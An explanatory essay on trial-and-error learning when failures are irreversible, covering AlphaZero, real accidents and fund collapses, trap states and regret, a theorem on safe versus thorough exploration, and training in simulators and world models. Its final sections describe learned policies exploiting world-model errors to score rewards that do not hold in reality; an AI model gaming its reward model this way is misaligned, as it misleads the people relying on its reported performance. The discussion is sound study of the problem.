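# Learning when failed trials are irreversible or catastrophic

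## Trials that cost nothing and trials that cannot be undone

Trial-and-error learning means learning a skill by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. People, animals and some computer programs learn much of what they know this way. The main machine form is reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical score for its actions and changes its behaviour to score higher. Such programs have reached superhuman strength at board games by playing millions of games against themselves.

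A lost game of chess does no harm, but in driving, medicine, power supply or finance, a single failed trial can injure people, destroy equipment, bankrupt whoever ran the trial or permanently close off choices. A learner in those fields cannot fail millions of times, so researchers have looked for other ways for it to become competent.

### How a program learns from lost games

AlphaZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The program uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. For any position s, the network computes a probability p for each possible move and a number v that estimates how the game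 will end. The parameters start at random values, so the first games are close to random play.

Before each move the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that it has seldom tried so far, that the network rates as probable and that have led to promising positions. The share of simulations that passed through each move gives a refined set of move probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π, then does the same for the opponent, until the game is over. The rules of the game supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then changes its parameters, θ, to make the following quantity smaller:

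l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network's forecast was far from the result. The term −πᵀ log p is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The last term, c‖θ‖², penalizes large parameters. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Reinforcement learning has standard names for the parts of this loop. The position is the *state*, a move is an *action*, and the result at the end is the *reward*. A learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Exploration* means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. AlphaZero's designers built exploration into training in two ways. The program chooses moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, so it sometimes plays a move other than the most visited one. The designers also mixed random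 noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search. In matches, the program always plays the most visited move.

AlphaZero played 208 million training games across chess, shogi and Go. The 2017 preprint gives 44 million for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, compared the preprint with the final version, published in *Science* in 2018, and found that the Go figure had risen to 140 million while the other two had stayed the same. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, so the chess program finished more than 1,300 games a second. AlphaZero played both sides, so every game that was not a draw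 included a loss for it. After training, it played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then a world-champion program, and lost six.

Those training losses did no harm, for reasons that have little to do with the learning method. AlphaZero had an exact *simulator*, a model of the world in which it could try actions without real effects. Silver and colleagues gave it "perfect knowledge of the game rules", which it used to work out the position that would follow any sequence of moves. It also had an instant *reset*, which returned the pieces to their starting squares after a defeat. Nothing that happened on the board had any effect outside it. Training took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. But a lost game used no more processor time than a won game of the same length, so the designers had no reason to make the program careful.

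DeepMind trained a separate copy of the network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, an article for general readers, conceded that systems which master one skill often fail at slightly modified tasks. A learner of this type therefore needs new failed trials for each new task, which in a game take only computing time.

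### Four failed trials outside games

In 2015 Stephen Pettitt, aged 69, became the first patient in the United Kingdom to have a robot-assisted repair of the heart's mitral valve. It was also the surgeon's first such operation. He had practised on the equipment without supervision and had watched only four of these operations, according to *Robotic surgery and the coroner* by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. Stitches went out of line, the surgeon could not position the ring that supports the valve, and the bleeding was heavy. Two experts who had come to advise left before the end, and the team had no plan for switching to conventional surgery. Mr Pettitt died. According to BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*, the coroner heard that he would probably have survived a conventional operation, which carried a 1–2% risk of death. The loss here was *harm to a person*, and it fell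 on the patient rather than on the surgeon who was learning.

On 25 May 2021, an explosion badly damaged C4, a generating unit at Callide power station in Queensland, Australia. The unit's protection systems had failed to operate, most likely because it had lost its direct-current power supply, according to *Callide Unit C4 recovery* by the operator, CS Energy. Callide's other running units then shut down, as did several other power stations and high-voltage lines, and Queensland was temporarily separated from the rest of the interconnected grid. The explosion affected 470,000 homes and businesses, according to The QLDR's *Maligned power station back online after explosions*. Nobody was hurt. Running a power station is a kind of trial because the operators act without knowing everything that may follow, even though few people would call this everyday activity an experiment.

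The investment firm LJM lost the means to go on trading, which is *ruin of the learner*. LJM sold options, which work much like insurance against sharp market movements. The seller collects a payment at once and pays out heavily if such a movement occurs, as it did in February 2018. LJM's funds lost more than $1 billion, or more than 80% of their value, over two trading days, according to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A fund that has lost 80% must grow to five times its remaining value to recover, but LJM had liquidated its main fund by the end of March. The complaint accused the managers of misleading investors about the risks. LJM's founder denied wrongdoing and said the firm had fully disclosed the risk of loss, as GARP, an association of risk managers, reported. The case closed in June 2025 with final judgments to which the defendants consented, according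 to the SEC (2025).

A building project can fail without an accident. In the 1960s the Pennsylvania Railroad pulled down the monumental hall of its New York station and let developers put an arena and an office tower over the tracks. The work went as intended and the trains kept running underneath. But passengers were left with a cramped underground station, and everyone who has since planned to enlarge it has had to deal with the arena on top. The demolition closed off options, because the city could no longer keep the old hall or renovate it. Keeping such options open is valuable in itself, which is one reason to postpone an irreversible decision.

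### Costly, slow and irreversible trials

Trials in the real world can be expensive, slow or irreversible. People often object to learning by trial and error on the first two grounds, but irreversibility is a separate obstacle. A *costly* trial uses up money or materials, and a learner with a larger budget can run more of them. A *slow* trial takes a long time to give its result. A surgeon doing one operation a day would need about 120,000 years to match AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. Many learners working in parallel and pooling their results can shorten the wait. An *irreversible* trial leaves the world in a state the learner cannot reverse, and neither money nor parallel work solves that. A thousand funds following LJM's strategy in parallel would all have been ruined in the same two days.

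The three properties can also occur separately. A railway may need months to judge a new timetable but can withdraw it in a day. LJM's trades were quick to make and brought in money up front, but they ended the fund.

Irreversibility comes in degrees, and a practical measure is the money, time and effort needed to return to a situation as good as the one before the action. This is practically zero for a lost game of chess and was large but finite for Callide. The owners had to rebuild both the generating unit and its cooling tower, the first time anyone had done this for a major unit in Queensland, according to CS Energy (2024). The unit returned to service on 30 August 2024, three years and three months after the explosion (CS Energy, *Callide Unit C4 returns to service*, 2024). In New York somebody could buy the arena, clear the site and build a new hall, though a replica would not be the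 old building. No sum of money could have undone Mr Pettitt's death.

How reversible a failure is depends partly on whether someone is willing to pay to reverse it. In September 1998 another investment fund, Long-Term Capital Management, was about to collapse when fourteen banks and brokerage firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent it, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. LJM had no such rescuers. Preparation also matters. Without a plan for converting to open-heart surgery, the Newcastle team found each complication harder to recover from than the last. Such a plan might have let them reverse course during at least part of the operation.

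Whether a trial can be undone also depends on whose loss is counted. The patient died, while the surgeon gave up robotic surgery and the hospital stopped its robotic heart programme, but both carried on with other work. The Royal College of Surgeons learned from the case too, issuing guidelines on surgical innovation in 2019 after the coroner had written to it. Professions commonly learn in this way, but it is the kind of learning that someone designing a learning machine for hospitals would most like to avoid.

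### Traps and regret

Researchers usually describe problems like these as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward that follows. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters. A photograph of a chessboard is not enough, because a player may castle only if the king and the rook have not yet moved, and the photograph doesn't show whether they have. Silver and colleagues therefore gave the network the castling rights as an input, along with the number of times a position had recurred and the number of moves without progress. Nobody can list everything that matters in an operating theatre or a securities market. Nobody knows the probabilities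 there either, so a learner has to estimate them, partly from its own trials.

A *trap state* is a situation that the learner cannot leave, whatever action it takes. Liquidation was a trap state for LJM's fund, and death is one for a patient. Checkmate would be one too if the learner could play only one game, but the reset lets it play again. Researchers call an environment *ergodic* if it has no traps and the learner can get back to every situation from every other.

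*Regret* puts a number on the damage. It is the reward that a learner misses compared with a reference policy, such as the best possible one, over the same period. If the reference policy earns r*ₜ at step t and the learner earns rₜ, then over T steps

Regret(T) = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Suppose AlphaZero loses a game that the reference policy would have won. Its regret grows by 2, because a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, and the next game starts afresh. However badly it played its first million games, enough good play afterwards can bring its average regret per game arbitrarily close to zero. Now suppose a learner falls into a trap at step t, where it earns nothing, while the reference policy goes on earning r at every step. By step T, the regret from that one mistake is r × (T − t), which keeps growing with T, and the learner can do nothing to reduce it. This formalizes the idea of an *irreversible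 error*, or catastrophe, which no later good performance can make up for.

The formula's weakness is that it needs a number for every outcome. The rules of chess provide these numbers, but a designer would have to choose one for the death of a patient, and any finite number implies that enough successful operations would outweigh the death. Some designers prefer to forbid certain outcomes and let the learner pursue reward only within that limit.

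Either way, the learner has to recognise when a disaster is approaching, though it may never have experienced one. The managers of LJM gave investors an estimate of the most their main fund could lose in a day. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Risky Business Leads to $1 Billion Trading Loss, Charges for Fund Execs*, the SEC alleges that they took the fund's worst day so far, a loss of about 9%, doubled it and rounded up to 20%. That record contained only days the fund had survived, because the fund was still trading. AlphaZero could learn which positions lead to defeat by reaching them and losing. A surgeon, a grid operator or a machine doing similar work needs the same knowledge but cannot get it that way. How can a learner become good at avoiding outcomes it must never experience?

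## Why a learner with no prior knowledge cannot be both safe and thorough

A learner with no prior knowledge can find out what an action does only by taking it. If some actions are fatal, the learner must either leave some actions untried or risk being destroyed. Researchers have proved this formally, so every method for learning in dangerous settings has to give the learner some prior knowledge, accept some risk, or limit what the learner tries.

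### A delivery robot and two kinds of average

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step. A direct route takes only 10 steps, but it crosses a crowd, so every trip carries a 1% risk that somebody will wreck the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. The direct route earns 90 points if the robot gets through, so it averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, while the safe route earns 80.

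That comparison leaves out the deliveries a destroyed robot will never make. The chance that the robot survives k trips through the crowd is 0.99ᵏ, so its expected total from n trips on the direct route is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The safe route earns 80n points in n trips. After 22 trips the direct route is still slightly ahead, with an expected total of about 1,767 points to 1,760. After 23 trips the safe route leads by 1,840 to about 1,839, and the gap then keeps widening. The direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, which the safe route passes on trip 112.

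Baumann and colleagues call a stream of rewards ergodic if the average over many learners at one moment equals the average over time for a single learner. On the safe route both averages are 80. On the direct route, a large fleet of new robots averages 89 points on its first trip, but a single robot that keeps taking that route through the crowd will almost certainly be destroyed, and its average over an unlimited number of trips is zero. The averages differ because the robot's destruction is a trap state. In an ergodic environment, where the learner can always get back, the two averages agree in the long run under fairly mild conditions. The averages can also differ without a trap state, as in a coin-toss investment that grows on average while nearly every investor loses money.

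The robot's designer knows about the 1% risk, but a robot that had to discover it would probably be misled by its own experience. It has a 79% chance of completing its first 23 trips unharmed, and it would then have 2,070 points, more than the safe route gives. Its record would contain no sign of danger, much as LJM's record contained only days that the fund had survived.

### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

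Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step and Hell gives 0. A learner picks the left-hand action with probability p. If Heaven is on the left, it ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p, and if Heaven is on the right, with probability p. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so every learner has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps in at least one version of the problem. A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this, because the learner has no information about which side Heaven is on when it chooses.

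Avoiding the risk doesn't remove the regret either. Suppose the learner has a familiar action that pays 0.5 at every step, and one untried action that leads to either Heaven or Hell. If it tries the new action at the start with probability q, and otherwise never tries it, its expected regret per step is 0.5 × (1 − q) if the action leads to Heaven and 0.5 × q if it leads to Hell. For any q, at least one of these is 0.25 or more. A learner that never tries the action is safe, but it may miss half of the available reward forever.

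### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are nevertheless proven to have average regret that shrinks to zero. They typically explore by favouring actions they have seldom tried. R-MAX, for example, plans as if every action it does not yet know well would earn the largest reward available. This works well if the worst outcome is a temporary loss.

The proofs therefore assume that the learner can recover from any error. Some assume periodic resets, such as AlphaZero had after every game, and others assume that the environment is ergodic. Plaut and colleagues point out that the assumption can also be hidden in the definition of regret. Some researchers compare the learner with a reference policy only in the states the learner has reached. By that measure, a learner in Hell has no further regret, because no action available there would earn more.

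Theorists had known for some time that they needed assumptions of this kind. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) studies policies whose average reward eventually matches the best possible in every environment of a given class. Such a policy exists for ergodic Markov decision processes, but not for every class, and Hutter warns that including all environments leads "at best to negative results". *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) attributes the difficulty to traps.

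Unreachable states cause trouble for a learner even where nothing is dangerous. A learner that assumes the best about unfamiliar states can keep looking for one it cannot reach. According to *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018), the regret of the usual optimistic algorithms then grows in proportion to time. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids this. It also proves that no algorithm can achieve very slow, logarithmic growth of regret in such problems without first going through a period of steadily accumulating regret, whose length is exponential in the parameters of the problem.

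In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own from a crash. Most physical systems, they argued, would break before the learner had explored a reasonable amount. A person learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter, by contrast, lifts it just off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by switching it off.

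Moldovan and Abbeel define a policy as safe at level δ if, whenever the experiment is called off, the learner can still return to its starting state with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so they substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot apply either condition, because it has no beliefs about how the world works from which to estimate its chance of returning, and no way to learn anything about an action before taking it.

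*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured how much resets matter by training a simulated robot arm to move objects around a table, where anything that fell off the edge was permanently out of reach. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the robot permanently stuck rose from 10% to 95% among learners without resets, but stayed at zero among learners with them. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, since a reset rescues a learner that would otherwise be stuck. A more informative comparison added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with the robot stuck, so the difficulty of the task could not explain the earlier failures.

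In a simpler navigation task, they also tested a learner that planned with a world model, a simulator it had learned from data. Its final policy crossed the danger zone without ever getting caught, but the learner had fallen into the trap during exploration, and did so more often when the trap was larger.

If a learner runs a risk εₜ of falling into a trap at step t, its chance of still being free after T steps is

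(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_T)

With a constant risk this product goes to zero, as it does for the delivery robot. It stays above zero if the risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. A learner might therefore survive if it could reduce its exploration fast enough and still be sure of ending up with a good policy.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that a learner cannot be both safe and thorough if its guarantee must cover every environment that a computer program could describe. Some of these environments contain traps, and some have rules that change without warning.

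The guarantee in question is *asymptotic optimality*. Let h be everything that has happened to the learner so far. V^π(h) is the average future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with distant rewards counting for less, that it can expect if it continues with its policy π. V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The learner is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class and with probability 1,

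V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history h grows longer

Both values are calculated from the same history, so a learner stuck in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal. A delivery robot in pieces earns nothing, but the best policy would also earn nothing from that position, so the difference is zero. Regret measured against a robot that had taken the safe route would keep growing. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), a description of demonstration software for learners of this general kind, recommends taking the criterion "with a grain of salt". However, the criterion's leniency makes the theorem stronger, because the danger it identifies applies even to a learner with this modest guarantee.

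The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". The learner may still receive the maximum reward repeatedly, as long as its expected future reward does not approach the maximum. The theorem is that, for any event E, with probability 1 *either E happens or E becomes inaccessible*. "Inaccessible" means that, from some point on, the learner no longer has a recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring E about with more than a negligible probability.

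If E is the destruction of the learner, then either the learner is destroyed or it loses the ability to destroy itself. Lacking that ability does not limit a chess program, but an autopilot that could not possibly cause a crash would have very little control over the aircraft. Cohen and colleagues therefore call a learner that has lost this ability incapacitated.

The first part of the proof shows that the learner must try everything infinitely often. Suppose that it keeps getting the chance to try some manoeuvre but gives up after n attempts. Suppose also that a second world is identical to the real one until attempt n + 1 and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. A computer program could describe this world, so the learner's guarantee has to cover it. The learner never makes attempt n + 1, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world, the best policy has a value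 of 1 at every opportunity, because one more attempt would lead to Heaven. The learner's value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, and the gap never closes. The learner is therefore not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the premise. An induction on the number of steps extends the argument to manoeuvres of any length.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but not knowing for certain bothered him. An asymptotically optimal learner would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying unlikely.

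If destruction remains accessible, some course of action has at least a probability ε > 0 of causing it, and opportunities to take that course keep coming. The learner tries every course of action infinitely often, including this one. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. In terms of the survival formula, the learner cannot reduce its exploration fast enough to keep its chance of survival above zero.

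A weaker version of the guarantee requires only that the gap vanish on average over time. It leads to nearly the same result, in which destruction either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. Cohen and colleagues also examined three published algorithms that have one guarantee or the other, and found that all three try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

### What the theorem leaves open

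The theorem concerns learners that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Such a learner has to allow that an action which has failed a thousand times might lead to Heaven on the next attempt. People do not make this allowance. In the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post announcing the paper, a reader objected that he knows the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so he doesn't need to explore exhaustively. He added that when he tries a new food, he already has a good idea of what to expect. The poster, who had worked on the paper with Hutter, replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

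The objection is sound against the theorem, whose proof depends on far-fetched worlds that a sensible learner would dismiss. The reply rests instead on the Heaven or Hell problem, and it holds only where the learner's knowledge leaves both outcomes open. How often that happens in driving or medicine is an empirical question.

A learner can also give up the guarantee and weigh the possibilities. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, assigns a *prior* probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability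 of one half to the second action never giving a reward. At the start, a single try of the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent settles for 0.5 and will never know if the second action starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

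Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable, but whether it is depends entirely on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior" that Leike and Hutter constructed in 2015, which makes an agent nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as the policy yields tolerable rewards, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers that this belief is false. With a different prior, an agent using the same rule could walk into a trap. Weighing the possibilities keeps a learner safe only if it starts with roughly the right beliefs about what is dangerous, and it cannot safely acquire those beliefs through its own trial and error.

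### What designers can give the learner instead

Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups, according to whether researchers assume that errors are recoverable, that the learner has prior knowledge or that it has outside help. In practice, designers can give a learner:

- a model of the world, in which it can try actions and fail without real effects;
- a safe starting region, from which it can extend its experience in small steps;
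- demonstrations by people who are already competent;
- a mentor that it can ask in unfamiliar situations, an arrangement for which both Cohen and colleagues and Plaut and colleagues have proved guarantees;
- a bound on the damage, which keeps failures small enough to recover from.

The model and the safe region are forms of prior knowledge, demonstrations and mentors are outside help, and a bound on the damage makes errors recoverable. Any of these can be wrong or incomplete. For instance, the delivery robot would take the direct route if its model left out the crowd.

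## First view: practise in a model of the world

AlphaZero's losses were harmless because it had an exact simulator and an instant reset. If designers could build both for a dangerous task, a learner could fail in the model as often as it needed to and act in the real world only once it was competent. Waymo's driverless cars practise in a simulator for this reason, and traders test rules on past market data (backtesting).

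The case for this approach is strong. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, and the learner can go through disasters that it must never experience in reality. Designers can also set up rare dangers and repeat them until the learner copes. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) points out that developers can repeat whole training runs inside a model "for free" and keep the best policy.

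### A plasma controller trained in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. It uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, away from the walls. If the controller fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. Some machines cannot tolerate such a collapse, which is called a disruption. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) calls trial and error on a real tokamak "expensive and risky".

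Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The controller sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it as follows:

1. They defined a reward that measured how close the plasma's current, position and shape were to their targets.
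2. They simulated the plasma from known physical equations, starting each run from a state that they had reconstructed from an earlier experiment.
3. They gave the simulator some of the real machine's imperfections, such as noisy measurements, delays and voltage offsets.
4. At the start of each run they drew the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile at random, from ranges based on experimental data. These values stayed fixed during the run, and the learner could not observe them.
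5. They stopped the run and imposed a large penalty if the plasma exceeded an operating limit or entered conditions that the simulator represented poorly.
6. They ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days, and then transferred the finished policy to the real machine without further adjustment.

The fourth step is *domain randomisation*. Let ξ stand for the physical properties that the designers are unsure of, p for the distribution they draw ξ from, and J(π, ξ) for the total reward of policy π in a world with those properties. Training looks for the policy that maximises

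E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Since the learner cannot observe ξ, it needs a policy that works across the whole range. If the real machine's properties lie within that range, the machine is one more variant of the worlds in which the learner has practised. Designers can also vary the conditions at the start of each run. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes training for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, in which each run starts from a disturbed plasma, with coil currents up to 100 amperes above or below their usual values.

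On TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the learned one. In the basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 cm for the shape, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. The same method produced controllers for several harder shapes, and one that held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds. Other groups have since used similar methods. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a learned controller tracked its target about as accurately as the standard one while driving the coils less hard, and that it then ran on the real machine.

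Simulation suited this task because physicists already knew the equations and could calculate how a plasma escapes control. The learner could therefore lose control of thousands of simulated plasmas before it controlled a real one. Physicists could also set the ranges from earlier experiments.

### Learning the model from recordings

Nobody can write down equations for everything a household robot might touch. Designers can instead train a neural network on recordings of what happened after each action. In the simplest form, the network learns a probability P̂(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state and adjusts its parameters to make the following quantity small, summed over all recorded steps:

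−Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

The result is a world model. To practise in it, the learner starts from a recorded situation and chooses an action, and the model generates the next situation. The learner then responds to that situation, so an entire run can take place without contact with the real world.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied this approach to the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make increasingly good tools. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier program, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds through 100 million steps of live play. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings of people playing, which totalled 2,541 hours. Hafner and colleagues ruled out live play,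 though it would have done no harm in Minecraft, because a half-trained robot in the real world is often unsafe.

Training had three phases. In the first, the world model learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. Next, the designers added a policy, which learned to imitate what players did on the way to each of 20 goals, and a reward model, which learned to recognise when a player had reached one. Finally, they stopped adjusting the world model and let the policy practise inside it. The policy became more likely to repeat actions that led to better results than expected, and less likely to repeat those that led to worse results. A penalty kept it close to the imitation policy from the second phase.

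Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A different network, trained only by imitation, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's own policy also improved through practice in the world model, especially on the harder goals, so it learned things from practice that it had not learned from imitation. But its success rate fell steeply over the course of a long task, which would be unacceptable if a failed attempt could kill someone.

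Hafner and colleagues describe the world model as "far from a full clone of the game". A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But it took only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

They trained the model on all the videos but gave it the mouse and keyboard data for only 100 hours of them, and it still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with all the data. A model for a dangerous task might therefore learn about accidents from videos of other people having them, without any record of the controls, as long as such accidents have been filmed.

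Results from real machines are also encouraging. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four robot tasks to 75.1%, from 43.4% after imitation alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a plasma model trained on about 18,000 past experiments on the DIII-D tokamak. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* reports that policies trained in that model have worked on the real machine. *RISE* (2026) reports gains on several real robot tasks, but adds that a "non-trivial amount of real-world data remains essential".

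### How far a small error can grow

Policies usually perform worse when they move from a simulator to the real world. Engineers call this loss the *sim-to-real gap*. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how large this gap can be.

Let δ be the model's error per step, defined as the largest difference between the model's probability of any event at the next step and the true probability. Suppose δ is 0.001 for every state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a run lasts 100 steps.

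Now imagine running the same policy in the model and in reality, side by side from the same starting point. One can match their random events so that, at each step, the two runs separate with probability at most δ. After k steps, the chance that they have separated is at most kδ. Until they separate, their rewards are identical. Afterwards, the rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference over T steps is therefore at most

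δ × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = δ × T(T − 1)/2

For δ = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 4.95, so the model's prediction can be wrong by up to about 5 points out of a possible 100. The limit grows with the square of the run's length, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, and over 1,000 steps it is about 500 points out of 1,000. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a tighter limit that cannot be improved, but the error still accumulates.

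The condition on δ is hard to check in practice because the lemma is stated in terms of error in probabilities, while engineers often train a model to minimise the distance between the predicted and actual next state. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that this mismatch, more than the accumulation of errors, explains why learned models often do worse than the theory implies.

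### The missing crash

Even a model that meets the condition can hide a disaster. Suppose that a vehicle earns 1 point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards, and that it crashes with probability 0.001 at each step. A model that is perfect except that it leaves out crashes has an error of exactly 0.001. It predicts a total of 100 points for 100 steps. The true expected total is

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 95.2

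The prediction is off by 4.8 points, within the 5-point limit, but the chance of a crash during the run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A forecast can therefore meet the limit and still miss a crash risk this large.

The limit holds here only because a crash forfeits no more than the remaining points. If each crash also carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the true expected total falls to about zero, while the model still predicts 100. The lemma can include this penalty, but its limit then grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. If the designer refuses to assign a finite penalty to a death, the lemma gives no limit.

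A learned model can easily have this flaw, because people prefer to record competent behaviour. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, built a model of a four-legged robot from about an hour of real walking, or 180,000 time steps. (This is the roboticist Marco Hutter, not the theorist behind AIXI.) The robot already had a working walking policy and operated within a marked safety boundary, so the recordings contained no falls or collisions. A simulator built from equations, by contrast, can produce a crash that nobody has recorded, provided the crash follows from the equations.

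### Why training finds the model's mistakes

Training compares a huge number of policies and keeps those with the highest predicted reward. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Suppose that 1,000 policies are all truly worth 50 points, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The policy with the highest predicted value will have a predicted value of about 66 and a true value of 50. Practice in a model is attractive because it is easy to repeat, but more repetition also makes training more likely to select a policy that the model overestimates.

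The model's errors are also larger in some situations than in others. Recordings cover only the situations that the people or policies producing them encountered. As the learner changes its behaviour, it enters situations with fewer recordings, where the model is less reliable. *RENEW* (2026) calls the result *model exploitation*, where the policy finds events that the model predicts wrongly and gets high rewards from them that don't carry over to reality. *WoVR+* (2026) describes robot world models that generate realistic-looking but physically impossible sequences, and so show successes that would not have happened in reality.

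*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It shows that if policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or scores them all the same. This remains true if the learner considers only nearly optimal policies.

Such reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks when they must stay below a tolerance of ε points. With rewards between 0 and 1, it proves that no reversal exceeds ε as long as the learner's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count in its decisions, is at most

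H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For δ = 0.001 and a tolerance of 1 point, H is about 33 steps. A horizon of 100 steps requires a tolerance of about 9 points. So exploitation does limited damage if the model is accurate everywhere and no single step can do much harm, but dangerous settings with learned models often meet neither condition.

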